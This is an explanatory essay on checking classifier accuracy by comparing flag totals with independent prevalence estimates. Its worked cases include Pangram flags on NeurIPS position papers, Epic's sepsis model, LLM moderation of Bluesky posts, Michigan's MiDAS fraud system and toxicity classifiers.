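Using them as prevalence also leads to a strange conclusion. If only 1% of position papers were AI-written, Pangram must have wrongly given the top score to at least 27% of the human-written ones. At ICLR, where it flagged 1% of all papers, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the human-written ones. The auditor would have to explain why the same detector was so much worse on position papers. If its recall and false positive rate were instead the same at both venues, the earlier formula for the flag rate gives:

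difference in flag rates = (r − φ) × difference in prevalence

Since r − φ can't exceed 1, a 27-point gap in flag rates would mean a prevalence gap of at least 27 points. We can't tell from the comparison with ICLR which of these explanations is right.

The populations don't match well either. The ICLR figure appears to cover submissions, although the chairs describe it as covering accepted papers, which would make it a poor comparison for submissions. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes the detector company's scan of all 19,000 or so papers under review. A Nature article quoted by the education blogger Downes reports 199 fully AI-generated manuscripts among those submitted, or 1.0% of ICLR's 19,525 valid submissions. This figure is probably somewhat low because, according to Emi, the conference had removed some fully AI-generated papers before the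 scan.

The 8.2% from the track's previous year looks like a better match, but it covers only 536 papers. NeurIPS (2025) reported 657 submissions that year, of which the chairs rejected 140 without review. A later retrospective, NeurIPS (2025), put the number left for full consideration at 496. The 536 papers match none of these counts. If the missing 121 submissions had all scored 100%, the rate for the whole 2025 pool would have been 25%, and the minimum share of 2026 flags that must be false would fall from 71% to 11%. That assumption is extreme, but papers that chairs reject without review may well contain more AI text than the others.

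The track also changed between the two years, with a broader scope and a different timeline (NeurIPS, 2026). More importantly, authors' use of AI was probably growing fast. In the Evaluations and Datasets track, the share of papers scoring at least 90% rose from 0.8% to 9.3% in a year. Even a perfectly accurate 2025 prevalence estimate would have been out of date by 2026.

### Papers from before ChatGPT

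To test whether Pangram makes more mistakes on this kind of writing, NeurIPS used 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, as a negative control. The papers resemble many position papers in style and were written before ChatGPT's release. All of them scored below 50%.

If Pangram's false positive rate on such papers is φ, the chance of no flags among 159 is (1 − φ)¹⁵⁹. That chance drops to 5% when φ is about 1.9%, so 1.9% is the 95% upper limit. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly give the top score to about 18 papers if all 969 were human-written. It gave the top score to 273, so at least 255 of those flags should be correct. Only the other 714 papers could then be wrongly flagged, which lowers the limit on false flags to about 13.

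On this evidence, at least 95% of the flags are right and at least 27% of the submissions contain AI text throughout. The flag rate exceeded the comparison rates because such submissions were common.

This reasoning assumes that Pangram scores human-written position papers from 2026 much as it scores FAccT papers from 2022, but the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. For half the flags to be false, Pangram would have to give the top score to at least 16% of the human-written submissions, nearly nine times the upper limit from the control. Only a very large change in researchers' own style would produce that error rate.

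Other tests also found very few false positives on plain human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on a large collection of human and AI text. Pangram had false positive and false negative rates near zero, and was the only detector that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing much more AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) ran a slightly earlier version of Pangram on 306 abstracts published in 2013–2015 and got no flags, which puts the upper limit on the false positive rate at about 1%.

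Emi reports no false positives on any available ICLR or NeurIPS papers from before 2022, but acknowledges that Pangram was trained on some of them. The FAccT control has the same weakness if Pangram was also trained on its papers, but the independent tests make it unlikely that this overlap explains the whole result.

### Permitted copy-editing

The NeurIPS rule allowed AI copy-editing, but FAccT papers from 2022 contain almost none. The control therefore shows that Pangram rarely flags purely human prose, but not how often it flags papers that a person wrote and then copy-edited with a model.

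The chairs tested this with ten of the FAccT papers. They took one random 100-word passage from each and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 do everything from proofreading it to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted edits. In another test, GPT-5.5 completed passages that the chairs had cut short, and Pangram never flagged one in which AI had written 20% or less.

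Zero flags in ten is weak evidence, because the 95% upper limit on the flag rate is about 26%. If Pangram gave the top score to 26% of papers with permitted copy-editing, and all 969 submissions had only such editing, it would flag about 250 of them, close to the 273 it did flag. This comparison favors the authors, because the test covered single passages and the top score requires a flag on every window. But an author who uses the same model and prompt throughout a paper may trigger the detector throughout, so the chairs needed to test whole papers. If they had copy-edited all 159 FAccT papers and gotten no flags, the upper limit would have been 1.9%.

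A larger test by Karr and colleagues gave a very different result. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–2015, although it had flagged none of the originals. It flagged 80% of the rewritten abstracts from 2023–2025, but that figure is harder to interpret because Pangram had already flagged 15% of the originals.

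The gap between 64% and the chairs' zero is too large to be luck. If Pangram flagged 64% of copy-edited passages, the chance of no flags in ten would be about one in 30,000. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two tests used different kinds of edits. Karr and colleagues told the model to make each abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least one change. They present this as a stand-in for permitted assistance but acknowledge that it is closer to light rewriting than to correcting grammar. NeurIPS classes heavy line editing, restructuring and translation as "borderline permissible", and many authors probably can't say exactly where their own use falls.

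This kind of polishing could in principle account for all 273 flags. At flag rates of 64–80%, that would require roughly 340 to 425 papers, or 35–44% of submissions, to have been written by their authors and then reworded by a model. This again assumes that the classifier flags whole papers at the same rates as abstracts.

The Evaluations and Datasets track provides some evidence against this explanation. Its authors presumably had models polish their prose too, yet only about 21 of 996 papers scored 100%. If only half of the 996 papers would have met the position track's rule, and all 21 flags were in that half, the false positive rate would be about 4%. That rate implies at most about 41 false flags among the position papers, so at least 85% of the 273 flags would be right.

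However, Pangram may respond differently to technical papers. Karr and colleagues found that text with more numbers and symbols tended to score lower, and that Pangram flagged 70% of the rewritten recent abstracts in computer science but 86% in political science. This difference compounds across a paper's windows. If Pangram flagged each window independently at these rates, it would give the top score to 2.8% of ten-window papers in computer science and 22% in political science. The chairs observed similar rates, 2.1% in the technical track and 28.2% among position papers. Polishing alone can't explain the results, because if every author in both tracks had done it, nearly all papers would have scored at least 50%, and only 44% of technical papers and 71% of position papers did. Still, the low rate in the technical track doesn't rule out a large number of polished papers among the position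 papers.

Professional editing by humans can also change a detector's false positive rate. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers before and after human editing. Among documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised one open detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study tested 13 detectors but not Pangram, so an auditor can't tell from it whether editing would raise Pangram's error rate.

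A top score is therefore strong evidence that a paper contains AI wording throughout, but much weaker evidence that its author broke the rule. If "copy-editing" includes having a model reword every paragraph while keeping the argument, many flags could be false.

### Smaller windows

The chairs recognised that a 300-word window could trigger a flag when AI had written only a small part of it. They ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words. To see how this affected recall, they also had ChatGPT write ten complete position papers:

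| Score | Submissions, 250–350-word windows | Submissions, 100-word windows | Recall on ChatGPT papers, 250–350-word windows | Recall on ChatGPT papers, 100-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 70.5% | 62.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% or more | 42.7% | 12.7% | 100% | 70% |
| 100% | 28.2% | 2.2% | 100% | 0% |

The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows also miss more AI text, so this 30-point drop does not mean that 30% of submissions had been false positives. With 70% recall and no false positives, a flag rate of 12.7% corresponds to a prevalence of about 18%. That estimate is rough because it depends on only ten papers, but lost recall seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

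The two window sizes also measure different things. If an author asks a model to write two sentences in every paragraph, the classifier could flag nearly every 300-word window but far fewer 100-word ones. The paper breaks the rule if those sentences contain new arguments, but may not if the model only rephrased the author's own, and changing the window size can't distinguish these cases.

Submitting more or less of the same text can also reverse Pangram's verdict. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) says he wrote an essay of about 5,000 words without AI. Pangram rated one section of about 300 words as 100% AI when he submitted it alone, but rated the whole essay, including that section, as 100% human. It also cleared the section when he split it into smaller pieces. This is one writer's experience and gives no error rate, but it is a reason to be careful with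 tests on isolated passages like those the chairs used. It also suggests that requiring flags across most of a long paper is much safer than relying on one passage.

### The rejections

The chairs used the smaller windows for their decisions and combined the scores with other evidence:

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author submitted several solo papers, or has another paper that the chairs rejected without review | 79 | Rejected |
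| 50% or more | Authors declared that they had not used AI, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80–90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors provide evidence |

The first three groups total 178 papers, or 18.4% of the 969 submissions, and their authors normally can't appeal. The last group has 123 papers, or 12.7% of submissions. The share that scored at least 90% is also 12.7%, or 123 papers, but these are different papers. NeurIPS lists only 77 papers in the row for scores of 90% or more. The other 46 may be in the two rows with extra conditions, but the announcement doesn't explain this.

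For 90% of the 178 rejections to be correct, at least 160 submissions, or 16.5%, must have broken the rule. For 90% of all 301 flags to be correct, at least 28% of submissions must have broken it. The FAccT control makes both figures believable if any AI wording throughout a paper counts as a violation. An auditor who counts only papers whose arguments came from a model has no good estimate to compare with these figures. NeurIPS did not publish results for the FAccT papers with 100-word windows, so the false positive rate at the thresholds it used is unknown.

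Some of the extra conditions are less independent than they look. Another rejection counts against an author even if it also resulted from a Pangram score, so one false flag can help produce a second.

The condition on declarations treats some authors who used no AI more harshly than authors who did. If an author truthfully declared no AI use and Pangram wrongly scored the paper at 50%, the chairs would reject it without an appeal. An author who admitted using AI could score 79% and face no penalty, unless another condition applied. About 365 submissions scored below 50%. If all their authors had truthfully declared no AI use, a false positive rate of 1.9% would imply about 7 other truthful authors whose papers were wrongly flagged. They could make up nearly a third of the 22 in this group. The 1.9% is an upper limit and comes from the larger windows, so the real number may well be zero.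 But an error rate that is negligible across 969 submissions could matter a lot in a group of 22.

Karr and colleagues argue that detector scores should never be the only evidence of misconduct, and that institutions should also look at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation. The chairs followed this advice for the 123 papers but not for the 77 they rejected on the score alone. They argue that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule, and that the research community shouldn't have to bear the burden of telling them apart. This is a reasonable argument for banning papers that read as AI-written, but a weaker defence of these rejections, because the announced rule allowed AI copy-editing and some authors may have followed it and still produced a paper that reads that way.

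The 123 papers' authors had until 15 June 2026 to submit a version history. It had to show the paper before AI editing, after the heaviest AI editing, and as submitted, with an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. The chairs' announcement predates this deadline, so it contains no appeal results.

A count of successful appeals would give only a lower limit on false flags. If 30 of the 123 appeals succeeded, at least 30 of the 301 flagged papers, or 10%, would have complied with the rule. The unsuccessful appeals might include some from authors who complied but wrote offline and kept no drafts, or who withdrew because preparing the evidence was too much work. Appeals also can't measure errors among the 178 papers whose authors weren't allowed to appeal. The chairs could estimate those errors by asking a random sample of 50 of these authors for their drafts and promising to reinstate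 any paper that complied.

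## How the check performs where the true labels are known

At NeurIPS we could only estimate how many flags were correct. For some other systems, researchers or officials later checked the flags case by case, so we can compare what the totals would have guaranteed with what they found.

Given the totals, precision can be at most π/f. True precision is π/f multiplied by recall, so it is close to this limit only when the classifier catches nearly every case.

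### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records company, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model raised an alert in about 18%.

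With those totals, at most 39% of the alerts could be right. The measured precision was 12%, because the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two Houston emergency departments, cites both figures. Together they imply an alert rate of 33% × 7% / 12%, or 19%, which differs from the actual 18% because of rounding. An outsider could have proved from the totals that at least 61% of the alerts were false, while the true share was 88%.

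Epic had reported much better performance. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition, based on billing codes instead of clinical criteria. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have caught at most the same third of cases, and probably fewer.

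Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four health systems. At each one they evaluated the model at the threshold where it caught 60% of sepsis cases. The share of visits flagged follows from the other figures:

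| Version and health system | Flagged | With sepsis | Highest possible precision | Recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan | 18% | 7% | 39% | 33% | 12% |
| Second, Michigan | 19% | 4.1% | 22% | 60% | 13% |
| Second, Oregon | 15% | 6.4% | 43% | 60% | 26% |
| Second, Emory (Georgia) | 8.4% | 3.5% | 42% | 60% | 25% |
| Second, MetroHealth (Ohio) | 5.4% | 1.8% | 33% | 60% | 20% |

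At Michigan, an outsider with only the totals would probably think the second version was worse, because it flags 4.6 visits per sepsis case, compared with 2.6 stays for the first version. Yet its precision is about the same and its recall is nearly double. The two studies included different patients, so their results aren't directly comparable. When Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same visits at 60% recall, the first had a precision of 7–14% and the second 13–26%. The ceilings on precision would then be 12–23% and 22–43%, correctly placing the second version higher. A change in the flag-to-prevalence ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless recall stayed the same.

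Error rates also varied a lot between hospitals. MetroHealth had the fewest sepsis cases per visit, which should lower precision, but its precision was higher than Michigan's. The model wrongly flagged 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis and 17% of Michigan's. The model's first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

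A small mismatch in populations can make the bound much looser. The second version of Epic's sepsis model can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so the study left out those who had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. An outsider who used the hospital's full sepsis rate of 5.9% instead of the study's 4.1% would calculate a ceiling of 31% instead of 22%.

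The unit of counting affects precision even more. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2–4% of the scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar difference at another threshold, with a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction. A vendor's per-patient precision could therefore be accurate even if nurses are right that false alarms are constant.

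Even these "true" labels partly depend on the model, because the study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate measured accuracy, although sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the second version came into use.

### Harmful posts on Bluesky

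Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested many classifiers on the same posts. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including one random sample from March to December 2025. Two members of the team labelled every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

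The paper gives the share of harmful posts in the random set as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another. The lower figure fits the results better, because every reported recall is a whole number of posts out of 24. At that prevalence, the bound gives these ceilings:

| System | Guidance | Flagged | Highest possible precision | Recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | | 0.3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
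| Gemini 3.5 Flash | examples | 3.0% | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 36% | 83% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 | examples | 7.1% | 34% | 92% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's policy | 9.7% | 25% | 88% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 4 | its own rules | 11.5% | 21% | 42% | 9% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 7% | 96% | 7% |

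Llama Guard and Shieldstral were trained specifically to detect unsafe content, and the other models are general-purpose. Shieldstral flagged 14 posts for every harmful one, so at most 1 in 14 of its flags could have been right, and the actual share was very close to that ceiling. Gemma 4 and Llama Guard (under Bluesky's policy) flagged almost the same share of posts, so their ceilings are almost the same, but Gemma 4's flags were right about twice as often as Llama Guard's.

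Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed closest to the human rate, flagging 3.0% of posts with the best examples and below 6% with every kind of example. With Bluesky's full written policy, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each flagged roughly 3–4% of posts. These rates are close to the 2.4% prevalence, but only 42–55% of the flags were correct.

Much of the excess flagging came from vague instructions. Models flagged the most posts when they had only a short definition of each category, and detailed rules roughly halved the flag rate. For example, the short definition of "rude" covers crude language without constructive purpose, while the detailed rule exempts swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. A model could therefore apply the short definition correctly and still flag far too many posts.

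For another set, Majumdar and colleagues picked 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had not moderated. They judged 34.6% of these posts harmful. Llama Guard, using its own rules, flagged only 26.8%, so the check would find no excess, even though 39% of Llama Guard's flags were wrong.

The benchmark also shows that an unrepresentative negative control can badly distort the estimate. One of its sets contains only harmless posts from news media, universities, governments and similar organisations. Shieldstral flagged 7.25% of them. If an auditor used that as its false positive rate, the adjusted count would put prevalence in the random set at 30%, and 85% of Shieldstral's flags there would seem correct, when only 7% are. Llama Guard, with its own rules, flagged 15.3% of the organisations' posts but only 11.5% of the random ones, so the same adjustment would give a negative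 prevalence. The simple bound avoids both errors because it doesn't need a false positive rate.

The human labels are also open to dispute. The two labellers initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 24 they finally counted as harmful. Neither was a professional moderator, and they judged replies without seeing the conversation. But even if all 31 disputed posts were harmful in addition to the 24, prevalence would be about 5.5%, and at most 16% of Shieldstral's flags could be right. Gemini's flag rate, which is slightly above the prevalence based on the 24 posts, would be below this higher figure.

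### When flag volume suddenly rises

Majumdar and colleagues also changed the examples in the models' prompts. One version used the ten most typical posts in each category, and another used the ten in each category that most resembled the post under review. Switching from typical to similar examples raised the flag rate of Google's older Gemma 3 on the random posts from 28.1% to 55.1% and lowered its ceiling from 8.5% to 4.4%.

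The posts and their labels were the same in both versions, and newly detected harmful posts could explain at most 2.4 points of the 27-point rise, so nearly all the new flags must be errors. Llama 4 Scout's flag rate also more than doubled, from 23.1% to 49.2%. Across the ten models in this test, false flags for rudeness rose from 523 to 1,247, possibly because the models relied on superficial similarities between the examples and the new post.

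Outside an experiment, the population can change along with the flag volume. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's first sepsis model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which cut the number of patients by 35% and left a sicker group. With the same number of alerts, this drop would have raised the share to 14%, but the number of alerts also rose by 43%. The study didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell how many of the additional alerts were wrong.

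Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar jump after October 2013, when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported, and often issued a fraud finding for a discrepancy without human review. Kruth (2015), in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*, reported more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* (2016) gives nearly 27,000, which it puts at only about double the 2012 figure. Both comparisons could be true if 2012 was well above average.

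If an auditor had assumed that the old volume was the true amount of fraud, the fivefold increase would have implied that at least 80% of the 2014 findings were false, and the doubling would have implied at least 50%.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases by mid-2015 and was wrong in 93% of those that state officials later reviewed. That widely quoted figure comes from 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that in the larger final review, officials reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of 22,589 that also involved staff. The combined reversal rate is about 70%.

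The fivefold comparison therefore came close for the purely automated findings, but its "guarantee" of 80% was too high for the whole group. The assumption behind it was wrong because past findings count only the fraud that staff detected.

Other changes could also have caused the rise. The state had MiDAS re-examine claims going back to 2007, and the Detroit Free Press article *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017) quotes an agency spokesman saying that the 2013–2015 totals include these cases. If Michigan had 10,000 fraudulent claims a year and staff caught half of them, they would have missed 30,000 over six years, enough to explain the entire 2014 figure without any false findings. Automated matching might also have caught more of the current fraud than staff had.

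The same agency later saw an even larger increase, from 4,506 investigations opened in 2018 to 30,938 in 2023, with the year not yet over. It largely credited its own efforts against fraud (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). Opening an investigation is a much weaker step than issuing a fraud finding, but a rule that treated any fivefold rise as proof of error would have classified this increase as an error too.

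The 2014 jump still justified reading some cases, especially since it coincided with a new system that made decisions without human review. If 85% of the computer-only findings were wrong, officials reviewing a random sample of 100 could have expected to reverse between 78 and 92. Waiting for appeals was a poor alternative, because claimants had only 30 days to appeal and some never received the notice. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total.

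State audits of unemployment benefits already offered a better comparison than past volume. The US Department of Labor has each state audit a random sample of benefit payments, with 360 to 480 cases a year (*Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payments*). These audits don't depend on whom a fraud system flags. However, the department's *Unemployment Insurance Integrity Rates* (2004) reports fraud as a share of money paid and warns that states define fraud differently. An auditor checking flag volume would have had to convert the rate into a share of claims and use older audits for the older claims.

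### Why the fraud findings were wrong

Many of the false findings came from averaging a quarter's wages across all its weeks. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* describes a woman who started a job on 14 February 2014. The system apparently spread her January to March wages evenly over 13 weeks, so she seemed to have been working while she collected benefits. Midway through the final review, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to this kind of averaging. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* adds that a data import fault left the system without information it needed.

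The agency had earlier denied that the system was at fault. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, the agency's spokesman blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information.

In its final account, the state said that most reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 72%. It also changes what the reversals show, because those MiDAS flags would have been correct as flags for overpayment. They were wrong because the agency called them fraud and charged a penalty of four times the overpayment.

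A reversal also doesn't prove that a claimant was honest. Officials reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many didn't, so some reversed cases may have been real fraud that the state couldn't prove. Even so, the errors were serious enough that the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, in a settlement that a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

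### How loose the bound is

The gap between the guaranteed share of false flags and the true share has a simple formula. Let k be the flag-to-prevalence ratio. When k is at least 1, the totals guarantee that a share 1 − 1/k of the flags is false, while the true share is 1 − r/k. The difference is:

(1 − r)/k

For Epic's first model, k is 2.6 and recall is 33%, so the gap is about 26 percentage points. For Shieldstral, with a ratio of 14 and 96% recall, it is 0.3 points. The gap shrinks as the ratio grows, even if recall is poor:

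| Flags per true case (k) | Guaranteed false | Actually false at 90% recall | Actually false at 33% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 67% |
| 2.6 | 62% | 65% | 87% |
| 5 | 80% | 82% | 93% |
| 14 | 93% | 94% | 98% |

With ten or more flags per true case, the guaranteed minimum share of false flags is within ten percentage points of the actual share, whatever the recall. The check is therefore good at catching classifiers that flag many times more items than belong to a rare class, as Shieldstral and Gemma 3 did. With two or three flags per true case, it proves that a large share of the flags is wrong but may greatly understate how many, as it did for the sepsis model. It fails to detect false flags when a classifier misses so many real cases that its total flags don't exceed prevalence, as happened with Llama Guard on the borderline posts.

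## Following up a match, an excess or a shortfall

A bad prevalence figure can exaggerate an excess of flags, as in Michigan, and so can mismatched units or definitions. An auditor should rule out these explanations before calling any flags false.

Suppose a journalist learns that the social network flagged 20,000 fake accounts, while an outside study estimates that only 5,000 exist. At first sight, at least 15,000 flags are false. The table takes this excess through four checks, with an invented result for each:

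| Check | What it needs | Who can supply it | Result | Flags that must be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | A count of distinct accounts flagged | The operator | 3,000 flags are repeats, leaving 17,000 accounts | 12,000 |
| Definition | The announced rule, and the study's sample relabelled under it | The operator and the study's authors | The rule also covers spam bots, so there are 8,000 fakes | 9,000 |
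| Prevalence source | The study's margin of error and labelling mistakes | The study's authors, or a second study | There could be up to 12,000 fakes | 5,000 |
| Recall | A test on known fakes | The operator, or anyone who can run the classifier | Recall is 80%, so at most 9,600 flags are right | 7,400 |

Units are the first thing to check because asking the operator one question may settle them. Relabelling a sample takes longer, and a new prevalence study takes the longest. Any of these checks can eliminate the apparent excess. In Australia, the difference between counting children and counting accounts was enough to undermine the claim that platforms had removed too many accounts.

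Recall comes last because the first three rows assume that the classifier caught every fake, so correcting for recall can only increase the excess. After the third check, the journalist can already report at least 5,000 false flags, and a reliable recall figure raises the minimum to 7,400.

For a shortfall, the auditor should run the same first three checks with the low end of the prevalence estimate. The auditor should also ask whether the classifier screened every case the estimate covers. If it screens only public accounts and the study included private ones, the shortfall may come from fakes it did not screen.

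### Reading the flags

Anyone with access to the flags should read some before comparing flag volume with prevalence. A random sample of 200 flags is enough to estimate precision to within about 7 percentage points at worst, at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 6.9%). At one minute per flag, that takes less than three and a half hours. Estimating a prevalence of 0.5% to within a fifth of its value would take about 19,200 labels, or 320 hours, and would only put an upper limit on precision.

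The sample should come from all flags in the period, including any the operator later reversed, because leaving these out would hide known mistakes. Reviewers should see the flagged accounts mixed with unflagged ones, without the classifier's scores, so that they can't defer to the classifier. If the auditor suspects that one group of users fares worse, that group needs its own sample. A group with a tenth of the flags would contribute only about 20 of the 200 sampled flags, giving a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points.

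The same 200 flags can also be used to estimate recall, which equals precision times the flag-to-prevalence ratio. If 40 of the 200 are correct, precision is 20%, and with four times as many flags as fake accounts, recall is 80%. Even if the ratio is exact, sampling error in the 200 leaves a range for recall of about 59% to 100%. This estimate is rough, but it takes much less work than searching 980,000 unflagged accounts for missed fakes.

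The flags are also worth reading after a match, since equal totals don't show that any particular flag is right. After a shortfall, reading them shows whether the classifier is right when it does flag something.

### When the operator refuses access

Davy argues that evaluating an automated system always requires human judgement, and that counting the traces it leaves is never enough. A volume check partly meets this objection, because people usually supply the labels or survey answers behind the prevalence estimate. But they judged a different set of cases from those the classifier flagged, so the check is still a poor substitute for reading the flagged cases.

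Once flag totals are public, the operator can't stop outsiders from comparing them with independent prevalence estimates, and the comparison requires no personal data. If an outsider finds a large excess, the operator could refute a mistaken accusation in an afternoon by letting an independent reviewer read 200 flags. The operator may have an honest reason to refuse, such as its users' privacy, so a refusal doesn't prove the accusation. But it leaves the excess unexplained, so a regulator that can demand a sample has good reason to start with that operator.

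However, a regulator shouldn't use the ratio as its only reason to inspect, because it would miss any system that flags very few accounts, nearly all of them wrongly.

### Why a match makes a bad target

If a regulator required the number of flags to equal prevalence, any operator could comply without improving its classifier. The social network's classifier ranks accounts by score, so the network could raise the threshold until it flagged exactly 5,000, leaving the ranking unchanged. If 1,500 of those accounts were fake, precision would rise from 20% to 30%, but recall would fall from 80% to 30%. Flagging 5,000 accounts at random would also meet the requirement.

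*"You" Is Not Toxic*, the October 2026 study of how models label online comments, shows how much classifiers can differ at the same flag rate. It used 1.25 million comments on news articles, most of them labelled by four crowd workers. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, which gave a human flag rate of 7.6%. The study ran seven classifiers at their usual thresholds and again at thresholds that flagged 7.6% of comments. When a classifier's flag rate matches the human rate, its recall and precision are equal, so one column covers both. The precision figures at the usual thresholds are calculated from the reported rates.

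| Classifier | Usual flag rate | Usual recall | Usual precision | Recall and precision at 7.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-unbiased | 7.0% | 70% | 76% | 73% |
| s-nlp RoBERTa | 8.3% | 76% | 70% | 73% |
| martin-ha DistilBERT | 5.2% | 50% | 73% | 63% |
| CardiffNLP offensive | 15.5% | 77% | 38% | 56% |
| Detoxify | 3.8% | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| IMSYPP | 37.3% | 88% | 18% | 45% |
| Dynabench hate | 6.6% | 16% | 18% | 18% |

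Dynabench's usual flag rate was within one percentage point of the human rate, but more than four in five of its flags were wrong. This is partly because its developers built it to detect hate speech, and many toxic comments aren't hateful. The top three classifiers had an advantage because they had learned at least partly from these raters' labels.

Matching the flag rate did remove one large difference between IMSYPP and Detoxify. At their usual thresholds, IMSYPP's estimate was that the toxic share rises by 1.58 percentage points when an article's comment section doubles in size, while Detoxify's was 0.15. At the human flag rate, their estimates were 0.34 and 0.32, close to the human figure of 0.32.

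Other differences remained. In the human labels, the toxic share rose by 0.15 points when a reply thread doubled in length, but in IMSYPP's flags at the matched rate it fell by 0.20. A reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a civil one according to the human labels, and 2.47 to 2.85 times as likely according to the seven classifiers. The human labels also clearly ranked 74 pairs of news sites by their share of toxic comments, and Dynabench at the matched rate reversed the order in 19 of them. A regulator using Dynabench's flags to decide which site in a pair had the larger toxic share would often have chosen the wrong one.

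A classifier can also be biased against particular users even when its total matches. In the study, Claude Haiku 5.5 was set to flag about as many comments as the humans did, but it flagged harmless comments with four or more words like "you" and "your" about five times as often as harmless comments with no such words.

The human rate depends on what the raters see. Another group of raters relabelled some of the replies after reading the comment each one answered, and called 1.2% toxic. The original raters, who saw each reply alone, had called 7.2% toxic. An operator that tuned its threshold to match the original raters' rate would flag six times as many replies as the other group called toxic.

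### When the number of flags jumps

If the number of flags suddenly doubles, the auditor should first divide it by the number of cases examined, which may also have doubled. A rise in the flag rate can come from a change to the classifier, a change among ordinary users, or more true cases.

Two tests separate these causes. The first is to keep a fixed set of old cases and run the current classifier on it. If the classifier now flags more of the same cases, someone has changed it. The second is to read 200 of the latest flags. Suppose the social network's flags rise from 20,000 to 40,000, with the number of accounts unchanged:

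| Cause | Flag rate on the fixed set | Correct flags in a sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 2% | about 40 |
| The network lowers its threshold and catches 500 more fakes | 4% | about 22 |
| Genuine users adopt a habit that looks suspicious | 2% | about 20 |
| Fakes increase from 5,000 to about 30,500 | 2% | about 122 |

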